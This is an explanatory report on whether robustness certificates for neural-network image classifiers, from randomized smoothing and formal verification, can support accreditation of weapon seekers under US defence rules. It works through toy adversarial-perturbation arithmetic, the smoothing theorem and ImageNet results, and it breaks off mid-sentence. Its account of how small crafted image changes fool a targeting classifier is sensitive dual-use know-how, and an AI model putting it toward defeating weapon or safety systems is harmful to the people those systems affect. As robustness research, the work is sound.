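# Certified robustness bounds as evidence of adversarial robustness in weapons accreditation

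## What an accreditation authority needs to know about adversarial attack

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a neural network's output for one input, such as an image, will stay the same under every change to that input within a stated set. Researchers developed these certificates because someone can make an image classifier give a wrong answer by altering the image in a carefully chosen way, often too slightly for a person to notice. Armed forces now put these classifiers into weapons, and an enemy has reason to alter the images they receive. The officials who decide whether such a weapon may enter service therefore need evidence about how the network responds to deliberate deception, and a certificate is one candidate.

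For example, a guided munition might have a thermal camera, called the seeker, in its nose. After launch, the camera sends images to a perception model, a neural network that turns sensor data into detections, classes or tracks. In this example, the model receives a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns one of four classes: tank, truck, bus or background. Engineers trained it by supervised learning, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network) until its answers matched the labels people had given thousands of example images. The munition homes on tanks, so an enemy would like the network to return "background" for a tank. In some wars, the enemy would also be satisfied if it returned "tank" for a bus. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, lists automatic target recognition of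 this general kind among current military uses of AI.

### Accreditation

In US defence usage, "accreditation" formally applies to models and simulations. Live shots are expensive, so a programme tests a missile partly in simulation, and someone must officially decide that the simulation is good enough for that purpose. Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 5000.61 governs this decision, and a military standard, MIL-STD-3022, sets the format of the paperwork. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems, refers testers to the instruction when simulations supplement live data. Those simulations must pass verification (the software does what its designers specified), validation (it matches the real world closely enough) and accreditation.

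The same procedure does not obviously cover a seeker's network. As GAO notes, a "model" in the instruction is any "physical, mathematical, or otherwise logical representation" of a system or process. That might seem to include the network, but the network is a working part of the weapon and does not represent another system or process.

Weapons enter service through a different process. Developmental testers check the weapon against its specification, and operational testers try it under realistic conditions with the troops who will use it. Safety boards examine the hazards, lawyers examine its consistency with the law of war, and some autonomous weapons also need the approval of very senior officials. None of these steps specifically accredits the perception model. Here, "accreditation" means the whole approval as it applies to the machine-learning component, which is an authority's official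 decision, based on documented evidence, that the model is acceptable for a stated use. "Certification" can also mislead. The paragraph under that heading in the Department of Defense manual covers the certifications a programme manager must complete for the programme, not proofs about a network.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for senior approval. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon both before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Some weapons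 are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against incoming attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The munition with the thermal seeker may well be exempt from this review. The directive's glossary counts "fire and forget" munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximise the chance that only the intended targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons able to operate autonomously count as semi-autonomous through policy alone. The same network, with the same weakness, could therefore go to three senior reviewers in one programme and to none in another. The testing duties, however, apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whatever the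 acquisition pathway.

### What the rules require about adversarial inputs

The Department of Defense directive requires verification, validation and testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For systems with AI, the military departments must design for resilience "against adversarial attacks and spoofing", and testers must confirm that the AI "is robust according to design requirements". The directive sets no figure for robustness, so any figure against which to judge a certificate would have to come from the requirements that a programme writes for itself.

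The directive's definition of failure includes degraded performance caused by spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures. Minimizing failure means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and the department expressly rules out the reading that the safest weapon is one that never engages. A perception model that avoids errors by refusing to answer is therefore not automatically a success. The directive sets a standard of tolerable risk, whereas a certificate covers every change in a set and assigns no probabilities to the enemy's choice among them. Someone has to work out how the certificate relates to that risk.

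The testing manual is more specific, though its provisions vary in force. It concentrates on supervised learning, where test procedures are most mature, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until methods for testing them mature, so it applies directly to the vehicle classifier. It lists "robustness against adversarial inputs", alongside accuracy, as an example of what testers measure, and says that model testing "may include" evaluation "in the presence of adversarial attacks". Live-fire tests, which examine survivability and lethality, must include evasion, which the Department of Defense defines as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system so that it malfunctions or produces inaccurate results. They must also include data poisoning (tampering with the data used in training or testing) and interrogation (querying a system to learn about it). An adversarial image shown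 to the seeker is evasion, the only one of these attacks that the certificates at issue here address.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time; the 2023 text had replaced one from 2012. The deadline for the update was September 3, but in early December 2026 the 2023 directive was still the latest public version. An unpublished revision is possible, so the safe course for an accreditation authority is to treat the 2023 wording as the known text and expect it to change.

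The memorandum also gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standardized test methods for AI in national security to two White House officials for review. The methods are to be submitted at a suitable classification level and published only "where appropriate". The memorandum defines robustness as a system's ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances outside the intended operating conditions. A programme could meet that definition with good average performance across many kinds of weather and terrain.

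The directive, the manual and the memorandum neither require nor exclude a robustness certificate, and none sets a radius, which is the size of the largest change a certificate covers. The Department of Defense manual ties test practice to "the latest advances in science and technology" and gives fuzz testing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, as an example. It also calls for acquisition contracts to secure testers' access to a model's architecture and trained parameters. A government laboratory would need that access to compute many kinds of certificate itself instead of relying on the contractor's claims.

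According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence authorization bill in Congress would write into law some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons and require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety testing with legislators. There is also pressure for speed. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) made 13 recommendations for updating test policy, modelled on the iterative methods of leading companies. The directive also requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Rapid updating is awkward for certificates, because a certificate holds for one fixed set of weights and does not carry over to a retrained classifier.

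### Adversarial examples, norms and certificates

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the network errs, although the correct answer has not changed. For example, the network might classify an altered image of a tank as a truck.

The arithmetic behind this is easiest to see in a toy network that only computes a weighted sum. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds the results and a constant, and returns "tank" if the total is above zero and "truck" if it is below. For one image of a tank, the total is 0.4. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by only 0.00001, but the image has 50,176 pixels, so the total falls by about 0.50, to −0.10, and the answer becomes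 "truck". Few people would see the difference, because a change of 0.01 is about two and a half steps on the 256-step grey scale of an ordinary image file. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they often respond to small changes enough like one for the same attack to work.

A claim about such attacks must specify which changes the attacker may make. These changes form the perturbation set, which analysts usually define by a limit on size. The two most common measures of size are the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Choosing between them involves a claim about what kind of changes the enemy will make, because the same attack can be small by one measure and large by the other. If an attacker changes one pixel by 0.3, another by 0.4 and nothing else, the L-infinity norm is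 0.4 and the L2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The attack on the toy network, which changes every pixel by 0.01, has an L-infinity norm of only 0.01 but an L2 norm of 2.24. A hot object that turns a block of 20 by 20 pixels from black to white has an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of 20, so the change is very large by either measure even though it covers less than one per cent of the picture.

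Even a small perturbation set is too large to search exhaustively. If each pixel may move by up to two grey steps in either direction, it has five possible values, so an image of 50,176 pixels has 5 to the power 50,176 possible versions, a number with about 35,000 digits. A robustness certificate covers all of them at once. If *f*(*x*) is the class that the network returns for image *x*, a certificate with certified radius *r* establishes that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *δ* whose norm is at most *r*. The radius can be interpreted only if the norm is specified.

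The toy network's certified radius can be calculated by hand. A change of L-infinity size *r* lowers the total by at most 50,176 × 0.001 × *r*, or about 50.2*r*. The total started at 0.4, so the answer cannot flip while *r* is below 0.4/50.2, just under 0.008. This covers the change of two grey steps (0.0078) but not the attack at 0.01. In the L2 norm, the total drops by at most *r* times the L2 norm of the weights, which is 0.224, so the radius is just under 1.79. Both radii describe the same network and image in different norms, so 1.79 is not a stronger result than 0.008.

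Finding the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example usually takes a lot of computation for a real network, so certification methods tend to compute a lower bound instead. For example, a certified radius of 0.005 is valid for an image whose nearest adversarial example lies at 0.008. A successful attack gives an upper bound, so one at 0.01 proves that the distance is no more than 0.01. A failed attack at 0.006 proves very little, because a more skilled attacker might have succeeded.

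A certificate guarantees that the network's classification will stay the same within a given radius, even if that classification is wrong. A network that mistakes a bus for a tank may therefore have a certificate for that mistake. The usual summary figure, certified accuracy, counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at the radius in question. Suppose that the vehicle classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 test images, that 620 of those 900 have a certified radius of at least 0.008, and that 30 of its errors do as well. Its ordinary accuracy is 90 per cent and its certified accuracy at 0.008 is 62 per cent, because the 30 certified errors are excluded. For the other 280 correct images, an attack within that radius may exist, or the method may have been too weak to rule one out. As the radius increases, certified accuracy can only stay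 level or fall.

### Sampled tests and worst cases

Weapons testers already have a sound way to bound a classifier's error rate. They draw test cases at random from the conditions of interest, count the errors, and calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 independently drawn images, its true error rate is below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a classifier with a higher rate would have less than a one in twenty chance of classifying them all correctly. The Department of Defense manual strengthens this evidence by requiring an independent test set that the developers never see, that represents operational conditions, and that includes examples unlike the training data.

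The bound holds for images drawn in the same way as the test images. A well-chosen sample is fair evidence of how the network will handle dust, rain and bad light, because these conditions do not adapt to the network. An enemy can adapt. They may have read the weights out of a captured munition, or trained a similar network and searched for images that fool it, and once they find a change that works they will use it every time. The error rate in the field then depends on how often they can make the network fail, and the 0.1 per cent figure does not apply because it describes a different population of images.

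Adding random disturbances to the test sample does little to reveal vulnerability to attack, as the toy network shows. Suppose every pixel changes by 0.01, the same size the attacker used, but a coin toss decides the direction of each change. The changes mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.002 instead of 0.50. The attack was some 224 times as effective (the square root of the number of pixels) with no larger change to any pixel. The chance that coin tosses would flip this image's classification is below one in 10 to the power 6,900. A test team could therefore run noisy images until its budget ran out and see no failures, even though an attacker could make the network fail at will.

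Testers can do better by attacking the network themselves, and the manual requires them to include evasion in live-fire testing. A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that image. Unsuccessful attacks are harder to interpret, because the result depends on the attackers' skill and computing budget, and the directive's "adaptive" adversary is by definition someone who has seen what failed. This is the reason for wanting worst-case evidence, which shows that a given set of possible attacks contains no successful one, rather than only that testers found none.

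Certification only partly replaces sampling. Each certificate covers only one image and those close to it, and the image that the seeker records in battle will not be among the 1,000 in the test set. The 62 per cent in the example is therefore a sample-based estimate of how often images of that kind can be certified. The evidence is worst-case for the enemy's alterations but only statistical for the scenes the munition will meet, so an authority that accepts the certificates still has to assume that the test scenes resemble those it will meet in war.

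Two types of methods produce certificates for image classifiers. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most frequent answer, and gives a guarantee at a chosen level of confidence. Formal verification produces a proof by analyzing the network's arithmetic. There is disagreement about how much weight either deserves in an assurance argument, which is the documented case that a system is fit for its use.

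## The case for randomized smoothing certificates

An accreditation authority will usually have to assess a large network that a contractor trained and nobody fully understands, against attacks that nobody can list in advance. Advocates of randomized smoothing think their method suits this situation. The evaluator can treat the network as a black box, running it on chosen images and recording its answers, and the method works on networks of the size engineers use. The certificate also covers every change within the certified radius, including changes produced by attacks not yet invented. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) describe formal verification as strong but say it often requires too much computation to be practical, and they present smoothing as the scalable alternative.

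Smoothing gets these properties by certifying a different classifier from the one that the contractor delivered.

### The smoothed classifier

The contractor's network is the base classifier, *f*. The smoothed classifier, *g*, returns the class that *f* gives most often when random noise, *ε*, is added to an image, *x*. Formally, *g*(*x*) is the class *c* that maximizes the probability that *f*(*x* + *ε*) = *c*. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each pixel receives its own random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The evaluator chooses *σ* and uses the same value for every image.

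Suppose the seeker from the earlier example records an image of a tank and *σ* is 0.5, half the range from black to white. A person looking at a noisy version would see the tank through heavy static. If *f* returns "tank" for 99 per cent of the noisy versions and "truck" for the other 1 per cent, *g* returns "tank".

A typical draw of this noise moves the image by about 112 in the L2 norm (0.5 times the square root of 50,176 pixels). An attacker who moves the image by 1 hardly changes the collection of noisy images that *g* votes over. The attack on the toy network worked because the attacker chose the direction of every small change. To attack *g*, the attacker has to find a change that shifts the vote across the whole collection, and cannot choose the noise.

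The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier *g*, so it does not apply to a munition that runs the base network *f* once on each clean image. A programme that relies on smoothing therefore has to field the vote over noisy copies of each image as well as the network.

### The theorem and its proof

Earlier researchers had shown that such a vote resists small changes, but their guarantees were smaller than they needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. Let *pA* be the probability that *f* returns the leading class on a noisy copy of *x*, and let *pB* be the probability for the runner-up. Then *g* returns the same class for every altered image *x* + *δ* whose change *δ* has an L2 norm below

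*R* = (*σ*/2) (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below *z*. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The certified radius grows with the noise level and with the leading class's margin over the runner-up.

The derivation of the formula starts with one fixed change *δ* that the enemy might make. The noisy copies of the clean image form a cloud centred on *x*, and those of the altered image form an identical cloud centred on *x* + *δ*. The evaluator knows that *f* returns "tank" on a share *pA* of the clean cloud, and needs to know how small that share could be in the altered cloud.

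The images on which *f* returns "tank" form a region of unknown and possibly complicated shape. In the worst case, this region holds its share *pA* of the clean cloud but as little as possible of the altered cloud. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to test one statistical hypothesis against another, identifies that worst region. It consists of the images *z* where the altered cloud's density divided by the clean cloud's density is at most a threshold *t*, which is set so that the region's share of the clean cloud equals *pA*.

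No other region with the same share of the clean cloud can have a lower share of the altered cloud. Any such region must leave out some images with ratios of at most *t* and include others with ratios above *t*. Each unit of clean-cloud probability swapped this way removes at most *t* units of altered-cloud probability and adds more than *t*.

For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio at *z* is exp(*δ*ᵀ*z*/*σ*² + *c*), where *c* is a constant and *δ*ᵀ*z* measures how far *z* lies in the direction of *δ*. The ratio rises as *z* moves in that direction and doesn't change as *z* moves at right angles to it, so the low-ratio images all lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to *δ*. The worst network consistent with the real network's votes is a weighted sum like the toy network, however complicated the real network is.

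The rest takes place along a single line. Measure distance from *x* in the direction of *δ*, in units of *σ*. In these units the clean cloud follows the standard bell curve, so the boundary that encloses a share *pA* of it lies at Φ⁻¹(*pA*). The altered cloud has the same shape but its centre is at ‖*δ*‖/*σ*, where ‖*δ*‖ is the L2 norm of the change. The boundary is therefore closer to that centre by ‖*δ*‖/*σ*, and it follows that

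share for "tank" after the attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*).

The same reasoning in reverse limits what the runner-up can gain. Its most favourable region lies at the far end of the line, in the direction of the attack, which gives

share for the runner-up after the attack ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + ‖*δ*‖/*σ*).

"Tank" is certain to win if the first bound exceeds the second. Because Φ always increases, this happens when Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ* is greater than Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + ‖*δ*‖/*σ*, which rearranges to ‖*δ*‖ < *R*. The same limit applies to every other class, since each started with a probability of at most *pB*. The result doesn't depend on the direction of *δ*, so the guarantee covers every change smaller than *R*.

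In practice evaluators use a simpler formula. The shares of all the classes add up to 1, so the runner-up cannot have more than 1 − *pA*. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − *pA*) equals −Φ⁻¹(*pA*). Putting this worst case into the theorem gives

*R* = (*σ*/2) (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) + Φ⁻¹(*pA*)) = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*pA*).

With the shortcut, the evaluator has only one probability to estimate, but the radius is smaller when the losing votes are spread out. If "tank" has 70 per cent and the other three classes have 10 per cent each, with *σ* at 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.45 and the shortcut gives 0.26. Cohen and colleagues observed that the losing votes usually go to a single runner-up, in which case the two formulas give nearly the same radius.

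The toy network provides a check on the theorem. Its total for the tank image was 0.4 and the L2 norm of its weights was 0.224, so its true L2 radius was just under 1.79. Noise with *σ* = 0.5 makes the total vary with a standard deviation of 0.112. The total stays above zero with probability Φ(0.4/0.112), or Φ(3.57), so the certified radius is 0.5 × 3.57, which matches the true radius of 1.79. Smoothing a two-class weighted sum does not change any of its answers, and the theorem gives the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

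### What the proof assumes

The proof uses only the vote shares of *f*, so it holds for any number or type of layers and however the contractor trained the network. The procedure therefore transfers easily to other models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that take both images and text, and Figueiredo and colleagues extend the underlying argument to networks that predict the paths of vehicles or steer a small drone.

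The proof also holds however the enemy found *δ*, so stealing the model's weights or using a better computer than the evaluator's does not weaken the guarantee. Advocates see this as the decisive advantage over defences that have only survived testing, many of which later failed against stronger attacks.

The radius is also the largest that the vote shares can justify. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change larger than *R*, some network with the same vote shares would produce a smoothed classifier that changes its answer. A real network may do better than this worst case. When they attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17 per cent of the certified images, and within twice the radius for 53 per cent. An attack can only overestimate the distance to the nearest failure, so although the certificates were cautious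 for many images, for just over half they understated that distance by no more than a factor of two.

The theorem requires every noisy copy to count, and a weapon's software can easily break this condition. Engineers might reasonably discard noisy copies on which the network has low confidence and take the vote among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can then certify a radius within which the class changes. If the filter discards nine copies in ten and "tank" wins 90 per cent of the remainder, the theorem should use 0.09, the share of all copies that voted "tank", instead of 0.9. In one of their worked cases, the formula gives a radius of 0.19 although the class changes at a distance of 0.10. A fixed step that processes every copy in the same way, such as a filter that removes noise, is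 harmless because the evaluator can treat it as part of *f*. An authority should therefore check which votes the contractor counted.

### Computing a certificate

Nobody can calculate *pA* exactly for a real network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling. In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, the evaluator first runs *f* on a small number of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and takes the most frequent class as the candidate.

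The evaluator then draws a new, much larger set of *n* noisy copies and counts the votes for the candidate. The second set has to be separate because the candidate may have won the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would then overstate its share.

The next step accounts for chance variation in the second draw. The evaluator chooses a failure probability, *α*, and computes the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, a standard limit for an unknown proportion. If the true share equaled this bound, a result at least as good as the observed one would occur with probability *α*. If *α* is 0.001, the chance that the procedure produces a bound above the true share is at most one in a thousand.

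If the lower bound is above one half, the evaluator uses it as *pA* to compute the radius *σ*Φ⁻¹(*pA*) and reports the candidate class with that radius. Otherwise the procedure abstains, returning neither a class nor a certificate. If the initial guess is wrong, the procedure usually abstains, because a class that is not the real winner rarely gets more than half the votes.

The example of the seeker's image uses *σ* = 0.5, *n* = 100,000 and *α* = 0.001. If all 100,000 copies are classified as "tank", the true share could still be slightly below 1. Its lower bound *p* satisfies *p*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, which gives *p* = 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81, so the radius is 1.91. Other vote counts give the following results.

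| Votes for "tank" out of 100,000 | Lower bound on the true share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | Radius 1.91 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | Radius about 1.15 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | Radius 0.63 |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | Radius 0.12 |
| 50,400 | 0.499 | Abstention |

If the network classifies 1,000 of 100,000 noisy samples differently from the majority, the certified radius is about 40 per cent smaller than if all the samples agreed. Large radii therefore require a network that is almost never wrong under heavy noise.

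The radius from the unanimous vote, 1.91, is also the largest any image can receive with this noise level and this number of copies, even if *g* would resist any change at all. More copies raise this maximum slowly, from 1.60 with 10,000 copies to 2.17 with a million. The maximum is proportional to the noise level, but more noise also makes it harder for the network to recognise a tank.

The usual objection to randomized smoothing is the remaining chance of a false certificate. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a deterministic alternative, argues that even a rate below 0.1 per cent makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering the rate takes many more noisy copies. The claim about copies seems too strong. With the same 100,000 copies, changing *α* from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling on the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82, and the radius for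 99,000 votes by about 0.01. Two separate questions are whether the chance of a false certificate stays small when an enemy makes repeated attempts, and whether the computer's rounding of numbers invalidates the proof.

### Results on ImageNet

Researchers usually report smoothing results on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing is right 0.1 per cent of the time. An attacker limited to an L2 radius of 1.0 can change a single pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by about 8 grey steps each.

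In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of a sample of 500 ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. They reported that no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images, and that exact verification methods had not scaled beyond moderately sized networks. On smaller images, where they could compare methods directly, smoothing beat the strongest deterministic method at all but the smallest radii, even with the same small network design. The claim that only smoothing scales is now out of date, since *LipNeXt* reports deterministic certification of networks with a billion parameters.

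Smoothing can treat a network as a black box in that its theorem holds for any network, but the base network must have learned to recognise noisy images for the certificates to be useful. A network trained only on clean images may fail completely on noisy ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained with and without noise on ImageNet, with *σ* = 0.5. Ordinary smoothing certified 45.4 per cent of images at radius 0.5 when the base network had trained with noise, and 0.2 per cent when it had not. An evaluator can always get a valid result by smoothing a delivered network, but unless the contractor planned for smoothing, that result will probably be an abstention or a certificate for a wrong answer.

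In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided the retraining by putting a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, in front of an ordinary high-accuracy classifier. The diffusion model cleans up each noisy copy in a single pass, and the classifier then labels the result. The two networks together serve as *f*, so the theorem applies unchanged. With publicly available models and no further training, they certified 71.1 per cent of 1,000 test images at radius 0.5, compared with a previous best of 57 per cent. Part of the gain may come from the extra data their models were trained on, which the earlier methods did not use.

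The denoiser helps less as the noise grows. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes this to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, which leave the classifier with images unlike those it was trained on. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) instead trained one network to give consistent answers as noise increases, so that it denoises and classifies in one step. The network's advantage appears at the larger radii.

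| Certified accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | not given |

Lei and colleagues report that their method beats the 2022 diffusion denoising method at every radius, by 5.3 points on average. However, they reran the 2022 method with a smaller classifier and got 61.0 per cent at radius 0.5 instead of the original 71.1. Their network beats the original figures at radii 1.5 and 2.0 but falls below them at 0.5 and 1.0. Its main advantage is that it needs far less computation for each certificate. The highest figure at radius 3.0 in the comparison by Carlini and colleagues is 23.4 per cent, from a specially trained method of 2021. Progress since 2022 has therefore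 been uneven, and most ImageNet images still have no certificate at radius 1.5.

Some figures from 2026 need more caution. Lin and colleagues report certified accuracy of 58.2 per cent at radius 0.5 and 46.5 per cent at 1.0 from a network trained without noise. They approximate the network's response to noise with a simpler probability distribution and sample from that, rather than running the network on thousands of noisy copies. They describe the guarantee as preserved, but the Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the error from sampling the approximation, and their bound on the approximation error contains a constant that they do not calculate. Their ImageNet comparison is another reason for doubt. Ordinary smoothing of a network trained without noise classified 0.4 per cent of unattacked images correctly, while their approximation gave 67.0 per cent. It is hard to see how both numbers could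 describe the majority vote of the same kind of network. An authority should not accept these results as equivalent to certificates computed by sampling the real network.

Each entry in a row of the table uses the best noise level for that radius, so no single classifier achieves the whole row. The 2019 classifier with *σ* = 0.5 was right on 57 per cent of unattacked images and certified 46 per cent at radius 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 29 per cent at 1.5. It certified nothing at 2.0, because the largest radius it could certify was 1.91. The classifier with *σ* = 1.0 certified 19 per cent at 2.0, but it was right on only 44 per cent of unattacked images. A munition using the standard method needs one noise level, so its developers have to decide which radius matters most and accept lower accuracy elsewhere. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to ease this trade-off by choosing a noise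 level for each image, and reports strong results at both small and large radii. The choice of noise level must also be protected from attack, since the theorem assumes that the clean image and the altered image receive the same amount of noise.

These results are for photographs of everyday objects. A seeker with four classes has an easier problem than one with a thousand, but thermal images of distant vehicles may lose their distinguishing detail under less noise. A programme would therefore have to measure its own certified accuracy.

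### Certificates before fielding and certificates in use

An evaluator can compute smoothing certificates on labelled test images before the weapon enters service. The munition could also compute one for each image it receives in use. Both kinds of certificate use the same formula but provide different guarantees.

In the laboratory, a certificate is computed for a labeled test image, so the evaluator knows whether the certified prediction is correct. The evaluator also has time to use 100,000 or more noisy copies of the image.

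The accreditation authority still learns only a rate for the scenes the weapon will meet in war. A certified accuracy of 37 per cent on 500 test images has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, and the authority cannot tell from it which of the images reaching the seeker belong to the 37 per cent.

The fielded munition also has to reproduce *g*, with time for only a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues provide a prediction procedure that takes a vote over fewer copies and abstains unless the winner is clearly ahead. With probability at least 1 − *α*, it either returns *g*'s answer or abstains. In their ImageNet test with *σ* = 0.25, it abstained on 12 per cent of unattacked images with 100 copies, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000.

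An enemy can exploit the abstentions. A change just inside the certified radius may bring the vote close to an even split. "Tank" would still win a complete count, but the small vote would be too close to decide. The munition would then not attack the tank, even though it had not mistaken it for a truck. This counts against the weapon under Directive 3000.09, which does not treat refusal to engage as success.

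Evaluators can allow for this by certifying a winning margin instead of a bare win, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. With 100 copies and *α* = 0.001, the winner of a contest between two classes needs at least 67 votes. A class whose true share is 80 per cent or more will almost always get them. By the inequality for the share after an attack, the image with 99,000 votes out of 100,000 keeps a share above 80 per cent for "tank" under every change up to about 0.72. Its certified radius is therefore 1.15 if only wrong answers count as failures, and about 0.72 if refusals count too.

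A certificate computed in use applies to the image the munition is about to act on, which the enemy may already have altered. It establishes that *g* gives the same class to every image within *R* of the one received. If the enemy's change was smaller than *R*, the original image is one of these, so the attack did not change the class. Lin and colleagues argue that many safety-critical systems need each decision certified in this way at the point of use.

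The munition has no label for the image it receives, so it cannot check whether the certified answer is wrong. An enemy who can change the image by more than *R* may even move it deep into the region where *g* returns the wrong class, and the certificate for that wrong answer will be valid and have a large radius.

In-use certificates still support a useful rule, such as letting the munition engage only when the procedure returns "tank" with a radius of at least 1.0. If the enemy's changes are always smaller than 1.0, then apart from the chance *α* of a false certificate, the enemy can cause an engagement only where *g* would have returned "tank" for the unaltered image. Ordinary tests on randomly drawn, unattacked images can measure how often *g* returns "tank" for buses and trucks. Testers can therefore use familiar methods to assess part of a worst-case problem, the risk that an enemy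 tricks the weapon into striking the wrong object. This is probably the strongest argument for smoothing in a weapon, because the directive's main aim is to limit unintended engagements.

The rule does less to ensure that the munition attacks real tanks. A change of size *d* can reduce the radius around an image by as much as *d*. To guarantee an engagement under every attack smaller than 1.0, the unaltered image would need a radius of about 2.0, which is more than the 1.91 that *σ* = 0.5 and 100,000 copies can certify. The developers could add noise, which would reduce accuracy, or accept that the enemy can save some tanks by preventing the munition from engaging them. They would also have to run the full certification procedure in the seconds before impact. On a small embedded computer, Lin and colleagues needed 92 seconds to run it on a single thumbnail-sized image.

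## The case for deterministic verification

A smoothing certificate describes a vote over noisy copies of an image, and there is a small chance that the certificate is false. Advocates of deterministic verification want a proof about the network the contractor delivered, as it behaves when it runs once on each image with no sampling. The evaluator uses the network's weights to work out whether any image in the perturbation set would get a different answer from the original.

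The same tools can prove requirements unrelated to pixel noise, for example, that a collision-avoidance network never reports a clear path when another aircraft is directly ahead. Advocates also point out that certification officials have seen this kind of evidence before. Since 2011, the aircraft software standard DO-178C has had a supplement, DO-333, on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving what a program can and cannot do.

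### Searching for a counterexample

Many image networks alternate weighted sums with a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and returns that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and returns zero. A network made only of weighted sums is easy to verify, as the toy network showed, and ReLUs make the problem hard because each can be in either of these two modes. If the evaluator fixes the mode of every ReLU, the network reduces to one weighted sum, and standard methods for linear inequalities can settle any question about it. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2 to the power 300 combinations of modes, a number with 91 digits.

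To verify that the seeker's network returns "tank" throughout a perturbation set, the evaluator searches for a counterexample: an image in the set whose score for "truck", "bus" or "background" is at least as high as its score for "tank". If a solver proves that no such image exists, that proof is the certificate. If the solver finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that image, and the engineers can use it to find out what went wrong. An abstention in smoothing gives the engineers much less diagnostic information.

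Two kinds of general-purpose solver can carry out this search. A satisfiability solver guesses the mode of one ReLU, follows the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. A mixed-integer solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. To describe *h* = ReLU(*x*) to it, the evaluator adds a switch *b*, which must be 0 or 1, and a very large constant *M*:

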